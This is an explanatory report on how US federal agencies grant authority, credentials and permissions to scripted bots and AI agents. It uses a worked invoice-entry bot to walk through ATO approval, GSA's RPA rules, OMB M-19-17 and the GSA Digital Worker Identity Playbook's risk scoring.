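# Granting authority, credentials and permissions to autonomous AI agents on internal systems

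## What does it mean to let software act on an organisation's systems?

Most organisations run on internal systems that only some people may use, such as an accounting ledger, a payroll database, a store of contracts or a shared mailbox. Each has a way to sign in and rules about who may do what. Software now also signs in to these systems and changes records, often at night with nobody watching. Letting it do so means giving it some of the authority an employee has, and most of the vocabulary comes from the older practice of controlling what employees can access.

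Some of this software is simple, such as a scripted bot, which carries out a fixed sequence of steps written in advance. Robotic process automation (RPA), in which bots operate existing applications as a human user would, usually produces bots of this kind. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *RPA Program Playbook* (2020), which US officials wrote as a guide for their colleagues and not as official policy, compares RPA to a spreadsheet macro that can work across a whole computer.

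An agent is software in which a learned model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools, such as a function that searches a database or sends an email. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual cycle. The software takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further material, processes the results, perhaps takes an action, and returns a response. It may fetch more material several times before it responds.

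Handling a supplier invoice, for example, takes three steps: entering it in the ledger, approving it after checking that the goods arrived and the price is correct, and paying it. A careful accounts office treats each step as a separate right.

Suppose a scripted bot enters an organisation's invoices into its ledger. At six each morning it opens the accounts mailbox, copies the supplier number, amount and due date from each invoice into the ledger's entry form, and saves the form. If a field is blank, the bot moves the invoice to a folder for a clerk. The script's author can list every screen the bot will use.

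Now suppose an agent gets the job, with the instruction "clear this week's invoices". The model reads the mailbox, finds an invoice that does not match its purchase order, searches the contract store for the agreed price, and writes to the supplier about the difference. Nobody specified those steps in advance. It is also unclear from the instruction where the job ends, since "clear" could mean entering the invoices, entering and approving them, or paying them by Friday.

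### One request from start to finish

Take a single invoice for £4,200 and follow the bot's request to enter it, beginning well before the invoice arrives.

Somebody first registers the bot. NIST's *Glossary* for its identity guidelines defines a digital identity as a set of attributes that uniquely describes a subject within a given context. An identifier is a label that points to only one such subject; the bot's might be "ap-entry-01". NIST's *Digital Identity Model* describes the well-settled procedure for people, in which an applicant submits evidence of who they are, and the provider checks it, creates an account, and registers to that account one or more things the person will use to sign in. But a "subject" in these guidelines, issued in final form in July 2025 (NIST, 2025), is always a person, and a bot cannot submit evidence such as a passport. The US government calls anything else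 that holds a digital identity, whether a device, a service, a bot or an agent, a non-person entity (NPE). Registering an NPE depends heavily on a named human who answers for it.

Next the organisation issues a credential. In NIST's strict sense, a credential is the record that ties an identity to an "authenticator", the password or cryptographic device that its holder controls. The Federal RPA Community of Practice uses the word more loosely and counts user names and passwords themselves as credentials. The looser sense is more convenient for software, where a credential is anything used to prove an identity, whether a password, key, certificate or token.

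When the bot connects to the ledger at six in the morning, the ledger's sign-in service authenticates it, which means checking that an identity is what it claims to be. With a cryptographic key, this can work as a challenge and response. The service sends a random value, the bot's software performs an operation on it with the bot's private key, and the service verifies the result without receiving the key. The service also confirms that the key belongs to the account and that the account is still active. Authentication tests for possession of a secret, such as a key or password, so a thief with a copy of the bot's password would pass, and so would the bot itself after someone had rewritten its script.

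Once the ledger has established that the request comes from ap-entry-01, it must check whether ap-entry-01 may create an invoice, which is called authorisation. The standard account of authorisation goes back to 1975, when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They pictured a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard has to know who may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to identify himself. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file differs from permission to write to it. They called the holder of permissions a "principal" and described it as the unit of accountability in a computer system.

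The ledger may check whether ap-entry-01 is on a list of identities that can create invoices, or it may evaluate a rule. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, the catalogue from which US agencies choose their safeguards, describes rules based on the requester's job function, the action, the time of day and the sensitivity of the document. An administrator could therefore let the bot create draft invoices only on weekday mornings. In either case, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to refuse requests by default, so that it would block any request the administrator had forgotten to consider. They also wanted it to check every access to every object, even if the requester had passed a check before.

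Once the check succeeds, the ledger creates a draft invoice for £4,200. It also writes an audit record of which identity did what, to which object, and when. The Federal RPA Community of Practice expects such a record for every transaction a bot executes. The record's usefulness depends on the identity established in the first step. In many early US pilots, the bot worked under the login of the employee who ran it. If the ledger receives only that login, it will attribute the bot's entries to the employee.

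Eventually the organisation retires the bot, or begins to distrust it, and revokes its access. Revocation means taking away a credential or permission before it would have expired. NIST notes that if an administrator removes an identity from a group, the change may not take effect until that identity next tries to open the object. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier pointed out that letting a user finish with a file may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that it is sensitive, but cutting the user off immediately may cause serious disruption. For example, an accounts office that halts a payment run partway through a batch has to find out which suppliers have already been paid.

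### Least privilege and separation of duties

Security practice still starts from Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, under which ap-entry-01, like every program and every user, should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the chances for powerful programs to interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects that a privilege has been misused.

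The rule covered programs from the beginning, and later standards kept them in it. NIST applies it to users and to processes that act on their behalf, and its catalogue includes a periodic review of privileges, because a privilege can outlast the need for it. Another control in the catalogue stops software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. FedRAMP's *Access Control* page, which sets the terms for cloud services sold to the US government, applies this control to all software except what a provider has explicitly documented. Without such a control, a clerk in the invoice example who isn't allowed to pay suppliers could still pay them by instructing an agent that can.

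The smallest set of permissions a scripted bot needs is easy to find. It has to read one mailbox, create draft invoices and move files to one folder. It doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details, so it shouldn't be allowed to. An agency may already have the list in writing, because some security teams require a design document that records the automation down to the keystroke, according to the Federal RPA Community of Practice. There is no such list for the agent. It needed to open the contract store this week but may not next week, so it is unclear whether it should have that access. Booth and colleagues put an open question to the public about how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need.

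Separation of duties is the rule that no single identity may complete every step of a sensitive process. An employee who could enter, approve and pay invoices could invent a supplier, bill the company on its behalf and collect the money without involving a colleague. If the steps are split between people, the fraud needs an accomplice. NIST likewise says the rule lowers the risk of malevolent activity without collusion, and adds that security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. The Federal RPA Community of Practice uses the same three invoice steps as its example and concludes that a bot should face the same limits as a person.

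Saltzer and Schroeder described a rule closely related to this one, which they called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The principle also applies to software, but only if the keys are held separately. If one bot enters invoices and a second approves them, but both sign in with the same credential, anyone who steals that credential can do both. Someone who can edit both bots' scripts also controls both steps. The overlap can be harder to see when it spans several systems. A bot might hold only the entry right in the ledger but also have a payment right in the bank's portal from an older project, which is why NIST wants organisations to consider their systems as a whole when they write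 the policy.

Least privilege can allow a combination of permissions that separation of duties forbids, and agents make this more likely. Least privilege limits permissions to what a task needs. If a manager defines the agent's task as clearing invoices, and clearing includes payment, then the agent needs all three permissions and least privilege, read literally, allows them. An organisation that defines its agents' tasks broadly and then grants "what the task needs" can end up with an identity whose permissions it would never have given to an employee.

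### Authority, credential and permission

"Giving the software access" can describe three different acts, usually by three different people. An official accepts the risk of running the software; in the US government, the formal decision to accept a system's risk is called an authority to operate (ATO). An identity team issues the software a credential so that it can prove its identity. The ledger's administrator gives it permission so that the ledger will carry out its requests. The word "authorise" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the official's decision, the administrator's grant, or the check the ledger runs at six in the morning.

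Authority can exist without credentials or permissions. The Federal RPA Community of Practice reports that agencies commonly approve an RPA platform first and then put each automation through a smaller approval of its own. When an official first approves the platform, they have accepted a risk, but no bot can yet sign in to anything.

A credential can also exist without authority or permission. Suppose a developer creates an account for an experiment, obtains a key for it, and then moves to another team. The key still works, so software that holds it can authenticate to any system that recognises the account. No official has approved the software, and if the systems deny access by default, it can do nothing beyond authenticating. The key is still a liability, because whoever has it gains any permission later added to the account.

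Permission without a credential is easier to overlook. Suppose the security team revokes ap-entry-01's key after a scare, but nobody tells the ledger's administrator. The identifier can no longer sign in, but it still has the right to create invoices. If someone issues a new key under the same identifier six months later for a different purpose, that key can also be used to create invoices.

The most worrying combination is a working credential and a working permission with no authority behind them. The ledger checks the credential and the permission on every request, but it does not check authority, because the official's decision is usually recorded in a document and not in the access-control software. A payment can therefore go through even if no one has accepted the risk of it.

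An instruction does not grant authority, credentials or permissions. If an agent that can only create draft invoices is told to "clear this week's invoices", it will get as far as the approval step, where the ledger will reject its request. A busy administrator can remove the block in a minute by adding the approval right, and then the payment right. The agent will then finish the job, but it will also be able to spend money, and the official who accepted the risk did so for software that only enters invoices.

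## How does a government agency authorise a scripted bot?

US agencies fitted bots into their existing procedure for accepting the risk of a computer system. The procedure centres on the authority to operate (ATO). The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings, purchasing and shared technology for much of the government, has published both its general procedure and its rules for bots.

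### From the security law to the signature

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) and a circular from the Office of Management and Budget require every agency to run an information security programme (GSA, 2026). According to the Federal RPA Community of Practice, FISMA covers bots because an agency that sets up robotic process automation (RPA) has created an application that processes, transmits and stores its data. In 2020 there was no federal guidance on security approval specifically for RPA, so agencies followed the general rules.

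The steps in GSA's *Managing Enterprise Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) follow a NIST framework. After some preparation, staff rate the system low, moderate or high under the federal standard FIPS 199, based on how much harm would follow if outsiders read the system's information, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. For the accounts office's ledger, a leak of supplier invoices might only be embarrassing, but a false invoice could send public money to a thief, so suppose the rating is moderate. The rating determines which controls from NIST's catalogue the system must have, and GSA adds more if the system holds personal information. A bot can raise the rating, and the Federal RPA Community of Practice tells reviewers to check for this if, for example, the bot will modify personal information or need a new network port.

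The system's owner and security officer then write the system security plan. It describes the hardware, software, users, data flows and connections, defines the boundary of what the decision will cover, and explains how the system meets each control. GSA tells the writers to give the "who, what, when, where, and how" rather than repeat the control's wording. If a control is planned but not yet in place, the plan must include a deadline for it. If the writers think a control doesn't apply, they have to justify that with evidence.

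Assessors check whether each control in the plan is in place, works as intended and has the effect it should, and they record their findings in a report. The agency lists the weaknesses it still has to fix in a separate plan with milestones.

The authorising official reads the package and decides whether to grant authorisation. Under GSA's definition, the official accepts risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. The official can sign while some weaknesses remain, but GSA will not give a full ATO to a system that falls short on any of its listed critical controls.

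A standard ATO at GSA lasts at most three years, and a significant change to the system's security requires a new assessment sooner. In the meantime, staff scan for vulnerabilities, check configurations and keep the plan up to date. GSA can take a closely monitored system off the three-year cycle. The official and the agency's chief information security officer then review its performance figures twice a year to decide whether it can stay off that cycle.

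### Approving the platform before the bots

Once the platform has its ATO, each automation usually gets only a smaller review. The Federal RPA Community of Practice estimated that coding an automation should take no more than a week, with a few more weeks for testing, so few bots would be worth building if each had to go through the full ATO process.

At GSA, the platform gets an ATO and each bot gets an "approval to use", which GSA reserves for services and functions that run on something that already has an ATO. Its August 2026 list of these approvals includes bots, browser extensions and Google Apps scripts.

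When the official signs the platform's ATO, most of the bots it will cover don't exist yet. GSA adds each bot's approved package to the ATO later, so the ATO comes to cover automations that the official may never have examined. Protection therefore depends on the smaller review of each bot, and on whether the reviewer can tell from the paperwork what the bot will do.

An agency that is only trying out RPA may have no platform to approve. In that case the official can grant an authorisation limited by time and scope, such as an interim authority to operate or an interim authority to test. The Federal RPA Community of Practice traces this option to NIST's risk management guideline, SP 800-37. GSA has a comparable route for new applications of any kind, provided that they run on infrastructure with an ATO and the chief information security officer agrees beforehand. After a limited assessment,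 such as vulnerability scans and penetration tests (simulated attacks), an application can run for 90 days without a system security plan. After a fuller but still lightweight review, a system rated moderate can run for one year and a system rated low for three years.

The accounts office might use a 90-day pilot to see whether ap-entry-01 can read suppliers' invoices at all. The Federal RPA Community of Practice advises choosing pilots that touch few systems and avoid personal information, which speeds up approval. Success in such a pilot is therefore little evidence of how the bot would cope with more sensitive work.

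### Three places to run a bot

How much an agency has to approve also depends on where the bot runs. The Federal RPA Community of Practice describes three set-ups and expects agencies to move through them as their programmes grow.

In a desktop set-up, the RPA software is installed on one employee's computer and the bot uses that employee's login. The agency needs little more than its technology office's permission to install the software. The bot must be attended, meaning that a person watches it run, and the agency needs a control that stops this person from changing the code. Common standards are hard to enforce across individual laptops, and the Federal RPA Community of Practice recommends this set-up only for pilots. Some vendors instead offer RPA as an online service, which requires no installation but may be unable to reach the agency's internal data.

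A virtual desktop looks like an ordinary desktop to the user but runs on servers that the technology office manages. The agency must already own such a system. It then sets up separate environments for development, testing and production (the live systems). Developers can enter only the first two, and technology staff load the software, so the person who writes a bot can't also run it on real invoices. Virtual desktops can also host unattended bots, which run without anyone watching and need their own credentials. Some agencies put bots into production on virtual desktops while they waited for the ATO on a larger system.

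An enterprise platform is a central service that schedules, runs and monitors all of an agency's bots. It needs a full ATO, more money and a more skilled team, but it lets administrators see every automation in one place, keep passwords in a secure vault, and trace or reverse code changes. The Federal RPA Community of Practice also wants central software to monitor the logs and alert staff to abnormal activity.

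The invoice bot, ap-entry-01, starts at six in the morning, before any clerk has arrived, so it can't run on a clerk's workstation. GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023) allows no bots on users' workstations at all. GSA runs attended bots on virtual desktops and unattended ones on either of two enterprise platforms. An agency with similar rules would put ap-entry-01 on its enterprise platform.

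### The papers for one automation

Once the platform is approved, the accounts office has to get approval for the bot itself. The Federal RPA Community of Practice lists documents that a security team may ask for, and leaves each agency to decide which ones to require.

The process design document comes first, because much of the review refers to it. It describes, down to the keystroke, how people do the work now and how the bot will do it, and it names each system involved. For ap-entry-01 it would cover every step from opening the mailbox to saving the form, so an approver could see before the bot runs that no step opens a supplier's bank details. The Federal RPA Community of Practice compares the document to a contract between the office that owns the process and the office that manages RPA.

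A security questionnaire covers details missing from the list of steps: how the team tests the bot, how long the agency expects to use it, which accounts and groups it needs, what it connects to, and whether it encrypts data. The approver also learns whether the bot needs read, write or administrator access. The approver would have good reason to return the form if the accounts office requested administrator rights for a bot that creates draft invoices.

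The privacy review starts with a short threshold assessment of whether the bot will handle personal information. If it will, the agency may also need a full privacy impact assessment, which covers how that information is collected, stored and shared, and what could go wrong. Invoices from sole traders can show a home address, so ap-entry-01 might well need the full assessment. GSA carries out the full assessment for the system that holds the information, not for the bot, and publishes the final version.

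The owner of each system the bot uses may also have to consent. For the invoice bot, the owners are whoever runs the ledger and the accounts mailbox. They learn that the bot will be a new user and what it will do, and they can refuse it or ask for limits. If the bot moves data between two of the agency's systems, the owners may need a data-sharing agreement. If the data goes to another agency, the connection must have a security agreement.

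The team may also have to film the bot at work and narrate each step, so that officials who would struggle with the script can see what it does. A video is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the team picks the invoices. If they are all complete, the video won't show what the bot does with an invoice that has no due date. GSA also asks for an extract of the bot's workflow, which the reviewer can compare with the recording.

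Finally, the custodian of an attended bot, the person who runs it, may have to sign rules of behaviour. The approver then knows who will start the bot and that this person has accepted the conditions. The Federal RPA Community of Practice wants the custodian to be someone other than the developer or process owner. GSA has custodians only for attended bots, so under its rules ap-entry-01 would have no custodian to sign for it, and people in other roles would be responsible for it.

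### Simple and complex bots at GSA

GSA classifies its bots as simple or complex, depending on risk. After the privacy threshold assessment, the project team fills in a questionnaire that includes yes-or-no risk questions. Any yes makes the bot complex. If every answer is no, the bot is simple, and the RPA programme's security officer can approve it alone.

For a complex bot, the team needs approval from the owner, the security officer and the security manager of every system it will use. The RPA security officer then reviews the package and passes it to the RPA security manager, who makes the final decision. GSA doesn't let the same person be both security officer and security manager for a system, so at least two security staff look at the bot. The Federal RPA Community of Practice says that a bot moving data between financial systems deserves more scrutiny than one that sends status notices.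 This report treats ap-entry-01 as complex because a bot that writes to a ledger would probably meet at least one of the criteria for complexity.

If a bot has its own account, GSA's reviewers use the recording and the workflow extract to compare its permissions with the steps it performs, and correct the permissions where needed. Suppose someone has copied a clerk's permissions to ap-entry-01, including the right to edit supplier records. No step in the workflow uses that right, so the reviewer can remove it. Reviewers can apply least privilege in this way because the bot's steps are fixed.

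Where practical, GSA also wants the developer of an unattended bot to record how often the bot is expected to run and for how long, how many files it should read and write on average, and the most data it could publish. Ap-entry-01 might run each weekday for twenty minutes and open about sixty files. If it then opened four thousand files on a Sunday, staff would have a reason to investigate, provided that somebody was comparing its activity with the record.

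Reviews like these suit software with predictable results, which is how GSA describes RPA. GSA treats bots that use artificial intelligence or machine learning as exceptions, which both the RPA security manager and the chief information security officer must approve. It warns that the system security plan, controls and templates may all need changes.

Once the security manager approves ap-entry-01, the team moves it from testing into production. The approval covers the bot as the package describes it. If the team makes a change that affects the bot's approved security, it must submit the bot for review again with a list of what has changed. The requirements are stricter for a new connection. If the accounts office wanted the bot to look up prices in the contract store, GSA would require the team to resubmit the process document and the related ATO papers and get them approved again before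 the bot could connect.

Every bot's package expires when the platform's ATO does, even if GSA approved it recently, and needs a review before the bot can run under the new ATO. The team also has to update the privacy threshold assessment every year.

GSA has changed these rules several times. In November 2019 it began requiring updates to the security plans of the systems that bots used. Four months later it created the simple category, and for simple bots it dropped both the plan updates and the system owner's approval. The February 2023 revision appears to be the latest, and GSA's August 2026 guide to cybersecurity risk still sends bot requests through the same document. The 2023 text is inconsistent about the system owner's access form, which it requires for complex bots in one place but lists among the papers for a simple bot in another. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic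 Process Automation Program*, an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that GSA did not always follow its own rules.

### Terms from the system's owner

A bot may also need to work in a system that belongs to another agency, whose officials have not accepted the bot's risk. For example, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) owns USA Staffing, a hiring system that other agencies use. OPM's *Robotic Process Automation Request Form* (2026) sets out the terms for using bots in that system.

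An agency that wants to connect a bot has to submit the process design document and describe the bot's purpose, actions, expected risk, frequency and volume. It must also name people who will be responsible for the bot, whether or not it runs unattended. OPM wants every unattended bot to have its own account, labelled as a bot account, so that it can attribute each action to the right bot.

The agency must have each bot recertified every year, and OPM can ask for this more often if it considers a bot a critical risk. OPM may also audit what a bot has done, limit how many requests it sends per second, and end its access for any reason, including slowing the system down. An agency that relies on a bot in USA Staffing therefore needs staff who can still do the work by hand.

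If one bot breaks the rules, OPM will immediately shut off every bot account the agency has in USA Staffing, and keep them off until the agency has fixed the problem and shown that its controls will prevent another. This gives an agency a strong reason to supervise even its least important bots. Suppose another agency owned the invoice ledger and set the same terms, and the accounts office ran ap-entry-01 and four other bots there. A violation by any of the four would also stop ap-entry-01, and the clerks would have to enter invoices by hand again.

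## How is a bot given an identity, and who answers for it?

After ap-entry-01 is approved, the agency still has to create an account for it, issue a credential, and decide who will be listed as responsible for the account before the bot can access the ledger.

*Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum usually cited as M-19-17, set the federal rule for bot identities. Most of it deals with employees' smart cards and public services, but one clause is about identities that don't belong to people. It applies to hardware and to other non-person entities (NPEs), and it mentions both artificial intelligence and the software used for robotic process automation (RPA). Agencies must manage these identities from creation to retirement and ensure that each is "distinguishable, auditable,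 and consistently managed across the agency". They must also be able to bind credentials to the software and to update, revoke and destroy those credentials.

For the invoice bot, "distinguishable" would mean that the ledger separates its entries from those of a clerk or another bot. "Auditable" would mean that an investigator can later trace an entry to the bot. "Consistently managed" would mean that the accounts office runs its bots under the same rules as other offices.

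The memorandum, M-19-17, is still in force. In August 2026, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) listed it among the policies that agencies should follow when they manage digital identity. It replaced only one paragraph of M-19-17, on sign-on services for the public, and left the clause on bots unchanged. GSA's *Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Policy* (2025) is also based on M-19-17. GSA updated that policy to account for artificial intelligence, and it runs until the end of 2028.

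M-19-17 doesn't bind national security systems, although OMB encourages their owners to follow it. Its call for consistency applies only within each agency, so two agencies can describe and register the same kind of bot differently. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents.

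### Borrowed credentials and the bot's own

The cheapest way to sign a bot in is with its operator's login, as agencies do in desktop pilots. For most federal employees, that login relies on certificates on a personal identity verification (PIV) card. The Federal RPA Community of Practice accepts shared logins for pilots because they satisfy existing credential rules with little cost or delay.

A bot's use of a PIV card undermines the card's purpose. Under M-19-17, a PIV credential results from verifying a person's identity, vetting them, and tying them to the card. When a bot signs in with that card, the ledger correctly records the card as genuine but attributes the bot's actions to the cardholder.

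Suppose a clerk called Ruth lends the bot ap-entry-01 her login, and the office later finds a false invoice entered at 6.04 one morning. The entry is under Ruth's name in the ledger, but she may have typed it, the bot may have copied it from a forged email, or a colleague may have changed the script. FedScoop's opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes the same gap for agents: the log shows that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or the agent started the action, or whether the agent took an unexpected route.

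The bot also gets all of Ruth's permissions, including any that have nothing to do with invoices. When Ruth leaves and the agency cancels her card, the bot stops working.

An unattended bot needs its own credentials, with a certificate that marks it as an NPE. The ledger can then record ap-entry-01 as the author of its entries, and its administrator can remove the bot's rights without changing Ruth's. Agencies at the middle stage, which run bots on virtual desktops, often mix the two methods. The bot goes through the agency's single sign-on with the user's credentials, then signs in to particular systems under its own user name. One run can leave records under two identities, which an investigator has to match up.

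Some agencies instead run digital workers on service, system or group accounts, which usually belong to a program or team rather than one user. GSA found that they often do this because the people setting up a bot can't get an individual user account for it, or aren't allowed to. Daria Medved and Ken Myers, who worked at GSA on emerging technology and identity policy respectively, add in *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce?* that such accounts can carry excessive privileges.

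Bots that share an account usually get more permissions than they need. If five bots use one account, it must have every permission that any of them needs, so each bot also gets the other four bots' permissions. When staff trace a bad entry in the log, the account name narrows the source to five bots at best. Staff may be able to identify the bot from the entry's time and the machine it came from, but only if the bots run at different times or on different machines. They also can't disable the account to stop a faulty bot without stopping the other four.

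### Forms designed for people

An agency that wants to give its bot a separate account may be blocked by its own forms. The Federal RPA Community of Practice advises agencies to credential bots much as they credential people, because those procedures have existed for decades. But access to internal systems typically requires a social security number, which a bot doesn't have. The Community of Practice suggests reserving a range of mock numbers for bots or assigning a certificate instead. The bot's human sponsor or custodian is named in the form's supervisor field.

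These substitutes allow the form to be completed for a bot, but they put false data in a record about people. A staff count based on that record would include the bot unless somebody knew to exclude the mock range. GSA also found that forms for people include fields that make no sense for software, such as work station location, and lack some that matter, such as the custodian's name.

### Scoring a digital worker

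GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook*, published in January 2021 and now in version 1.3 (April 2025), sets out a four-step procedure designed for software. An agency scores the harm a digital worker could do, makes named people responsible for it, enters it in the identity system, and monitors it until it is retired. The playbook is guidance, and GSA tells agencies not to read it as official policy or mandated action, although parts of the current text use "SHALL" and "MANDATORY".

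GSA defines a digital worker as one that performs a business task much as a human user would and uses artificial intelligence or some other means to make its own decisions. A scripted bot like ap-entry-01 barely fits that definition, but Federal News Network reported that GSA also meant the guidance to help agencies launch and oversee RPA bots.

The score is the sum of six factors. If several descriptions fit under one factor, the agency takes the one with the most points.

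| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Supervision | Attended 0; unattended 10 |
| Most sensitive data within reach | Public 0; ordinary operational data, or low volumes of data on individuals without personal or health information 5; personal or health information 55; critical or safety-related data, or very high volumes of operational data 90 |
| Networks | None 0; internal or external 5; both 10 |
| Effect of the output | Internal business 5; outside organisations or public reporting 25; critical operations, health, safety or national security 90 |
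| Account privileges | No account 0; standard account 10; one administrator account 35; several administrator accounts 40 |
| Acting on its own insights | Does not act on them 0; acts after human review 5; acts without review 10 |

A total of 0 to 35 is Low, 36 to 55 Moderate, 56 to 90 High, and 91 or more Critical.

Suppose first that ap-entry-01 handles only company invoices that contain no personal information. It runs unattended, accesses operational data, stays on the internal network, affects internal business, and uses a standard account. It scores zero on the last factor because it copies figures and has no insights to act on. The table compares it with other workers, including two that GSA scored itself.

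| Digital worker | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot, company invoices only | 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 0 = 35 | Low |
| The same, but acting on its own insights without review | 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 45 | Moderate |
| Invoice bot that also sees sole traders' home addresses | 10 + 55 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 0 = 85 | High |
| Agent that settles price disputes with suppliers, no personal information | 10 + 5 + 5 + 25 + 10 + 10 = 65 | High |
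| GSA's example: software that fills a COVID-19 map from public websites | 10 + 0 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 0 = 35 | Low |
| GSA's example: hospital software that suggests diagnoses and treatments | 10 + 55 + 5 + 90 + 10 + 0 = 170 | Critical |

Personal information affects the invoice bot's score more than anything else about it. The lowest possible score for output is 5, so any worker that handles personal information scores at least 60 and is rated High, even if it runs under supervision and never acts on what it finds. One sole trader's address could therefore move ap-entry-01 up two levels.

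GSA calls some of the heavily weighted answers "triggers", meaning that they guarantee a minimum level. Personal information guarantees at least High, and an administrator account guarantees at least Moderate. Critical data or critical output guarantees Critical, although with critical output the total can fall one point short of that level. For example, an attended worker with public data, no network and no account would score 90 if its output affected someone's health, so a reviewer who only added up the points would rate it High instead of Critical.

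GSA lets an agency decide that Low workers don't need a digital identity, and concludes that its COVID-19 example doesn't need a unique one. But that software runs unattended and uses a standard account, as does the 35-point invoice bot, so each has to sign in under some identity. Without its own, a bot would likely use a borrowed login or a shared account, both of which GSA set out to discourage. The clause in M-19-17 also has no exception for low-impact software. An agency that wants to trace its bots' actions would do better to take GSA's other option and give every worker an identity, treating the Low ones as Moderate.

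### The sponsor and the custodian

At Moderate and above, someone documents why the agency needs the worker, and the agency assigns a sponsor, who must be a federal employee. The sponsor is accountable for the worker's compliance, oversees who has access to it, and answers questions from agency leaders. For ap-entry-01, the sponsor might be the head of the accounts office.

The sponsor appoints a custodian, who may be a contractor, to manage the worker from day to day. The custodian changes the worker's passwords or keys, maintains its access, monitors its inputs and outputs, and oversees any retraining of its models. Unattended workers such as ap-entry-01 also have a custodian under the identity playbook, but not under GSA's RPA security rules.

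GSA wants the custodian to have access comparable to the bot's. A likely reason is that a custodian with less access could use the bot's password to exceed their own rights. The custodian's actions would also be logged as the bot's, which is the reverse of Ruth's problem.

GSA says both people must acknowledge their responsibility at the start and then at least once a year, or at least every six months for a Critical worker. The yearly signature can reveal that a worker's sponsor has changed jobs, since the sponsor won't be there to sign, but it is little evidence that the sponsor understands the software. For Critical workers, GSA suggests a sponsor at the level of chief information officer or chief information security officer, though in its hospital example the chief information security officer delegates the role to the system's security manager.

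The custodian's job could also come to require more time than is available. GSA aims to keep the time spent managing digital workers under five hours a week. That may be plenty for a bot that copies sixty invoices a day, but it is not much for tracking the inputs and outputs of software that drafts thousands of diagnoses.

### Stronger keys for higher levels

The level also determines how the worker proves its identity. GSA adapts the three authentication assurance levels that NIST defined for people in its identity guidelines.

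A worker rated Low may use a password alone. One rated Moderate needs multi-factor authentication and a cryptographic key in hardware or software. One rated High or Critical needs phishing-resistant authentication and a hardware key that nobody can export. A hardware security module, a device that performs operations with a key without releasing it, is one option. An attacker who broke into the server could not copy the key, but might still be able to use it from there.

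Some of the rules reflect the guidelines' origin. GSA permits biometrics to unlock a Moderate worker's authenticator, but a bot has no fingerprint, so a person would have to supply theirs, and no one is present when ap-entry-01 starts at six. GSA also limits passwords for High and Critical workers to 90 days, although it elsewhere rules out proof based on knowledge at those levels. Moderate workers' passwords last 180 days, and cryptographic keys last a year unless they are compromised sooner.

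GSA prohibits shared authenticators for service accounts at every level. The sponsor or custodian must take part in registering the authenticator, and staff must check that the worker holds it.

### The identity record

The agency then enters the worker in its identity management system. A true-or-false field marks it as a digital worker, which is more honest than using a mock social security number. If the system requires a first and last name, GSA puts the office's function in the first field and "DW" with a number in the second. For example, ap-entry-01 could become "Accounts DW01", which people searching the staff directory would not mistake for a human employee.

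The record also names the sponsor and custodian. A second set of fields, which the agency may keep in another system, holds the impact level, the dates the sponsor and custodian accepted responsibility, and the dates of ethics and bias reviews. Federal News Network reported that Myers said in early 2021 that there was no formal guidance for those two reviews, so agencies that enter a review date may have done different kinds of review.

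For High and Critical workers, the record includes the range of network addresses from which the worker may operate. If the agency enforces that range, someone who steals the worker's password can't use it from a home computer. A wider range gives less protection. The one in GSA's hospital example contains 65,536 addresses, so anyone who had already broken into a machine on that part of the network would pass the address check.

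### Suspension and retirement

If somebody compromises an authenticator, GSA wants staff to suspend it within four hours, assess what the intruder could have reached, and issue a replacement after stronger checks. GSA calls this "immediate revocation", but software can do a lot in four hours. At ap-entry-01's pace of sixty files in twenty minutes, an intruder would get through 720 files in that time, and could probably go much faster. GSA doesn't specify whether the four hours start at the compromise, at the first alert, or when somebody confirms the compromise.

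Human operators must also be able to halt a digital worker at once. That would stop a faulty bot, but not a thief who had copied the bot's password and was using it from another machine. To stop the thief, staff have to suspend the authenticator itself.

Planned retirement, which GSA calls deprovisioning, can proceed more slowly. It begins when the agency no longer needs the worker, or is updating or replacing it. Staff back up its data, archive its logs and access records, remove its access to every system, disable its accounts, update the identity record, and tell the sponsor and custodian. Removing access as a separate step prevents old permissions from remaining after the credential is gone.

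GSA's original procedure had three steps and ended with the identity record. The current procedure adds a fourth step, monitoring and retirement, which brings it closer to the full lifecycle that M-19-17 requires.

### Is reach the right thing to measure?

Of a possible 250 points, running unattended and acting without review together add at most 20, or 8 per cent, while data and output can add up to 90 each. GSA evidently considers what a worker can reach far more important than how independently it works.

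Medved defended this view before the playbook came out, when few agencies let bots run unattended. She described their reluctance as a "mental barrier". According to Federal News Network, she called the move to running bots unattended "very minor" compared with the data and systems a digital worker could access and the damage it could do.

Her argument is strong for scripted bots. Restricting what a bot can reach limits the damage from every cause, whether a typing error in the script, a stolen password or a dishonest custodian. Supervision deals with fewer of these. A clerk watching ap-entry-01 fill in forms might notice that it had frozen, but would probably miss one wrong digit in a bank reference, and would not see a thief using its password elsewhere. The bot's own choices also add little risk, because reviewers have already read its steps.

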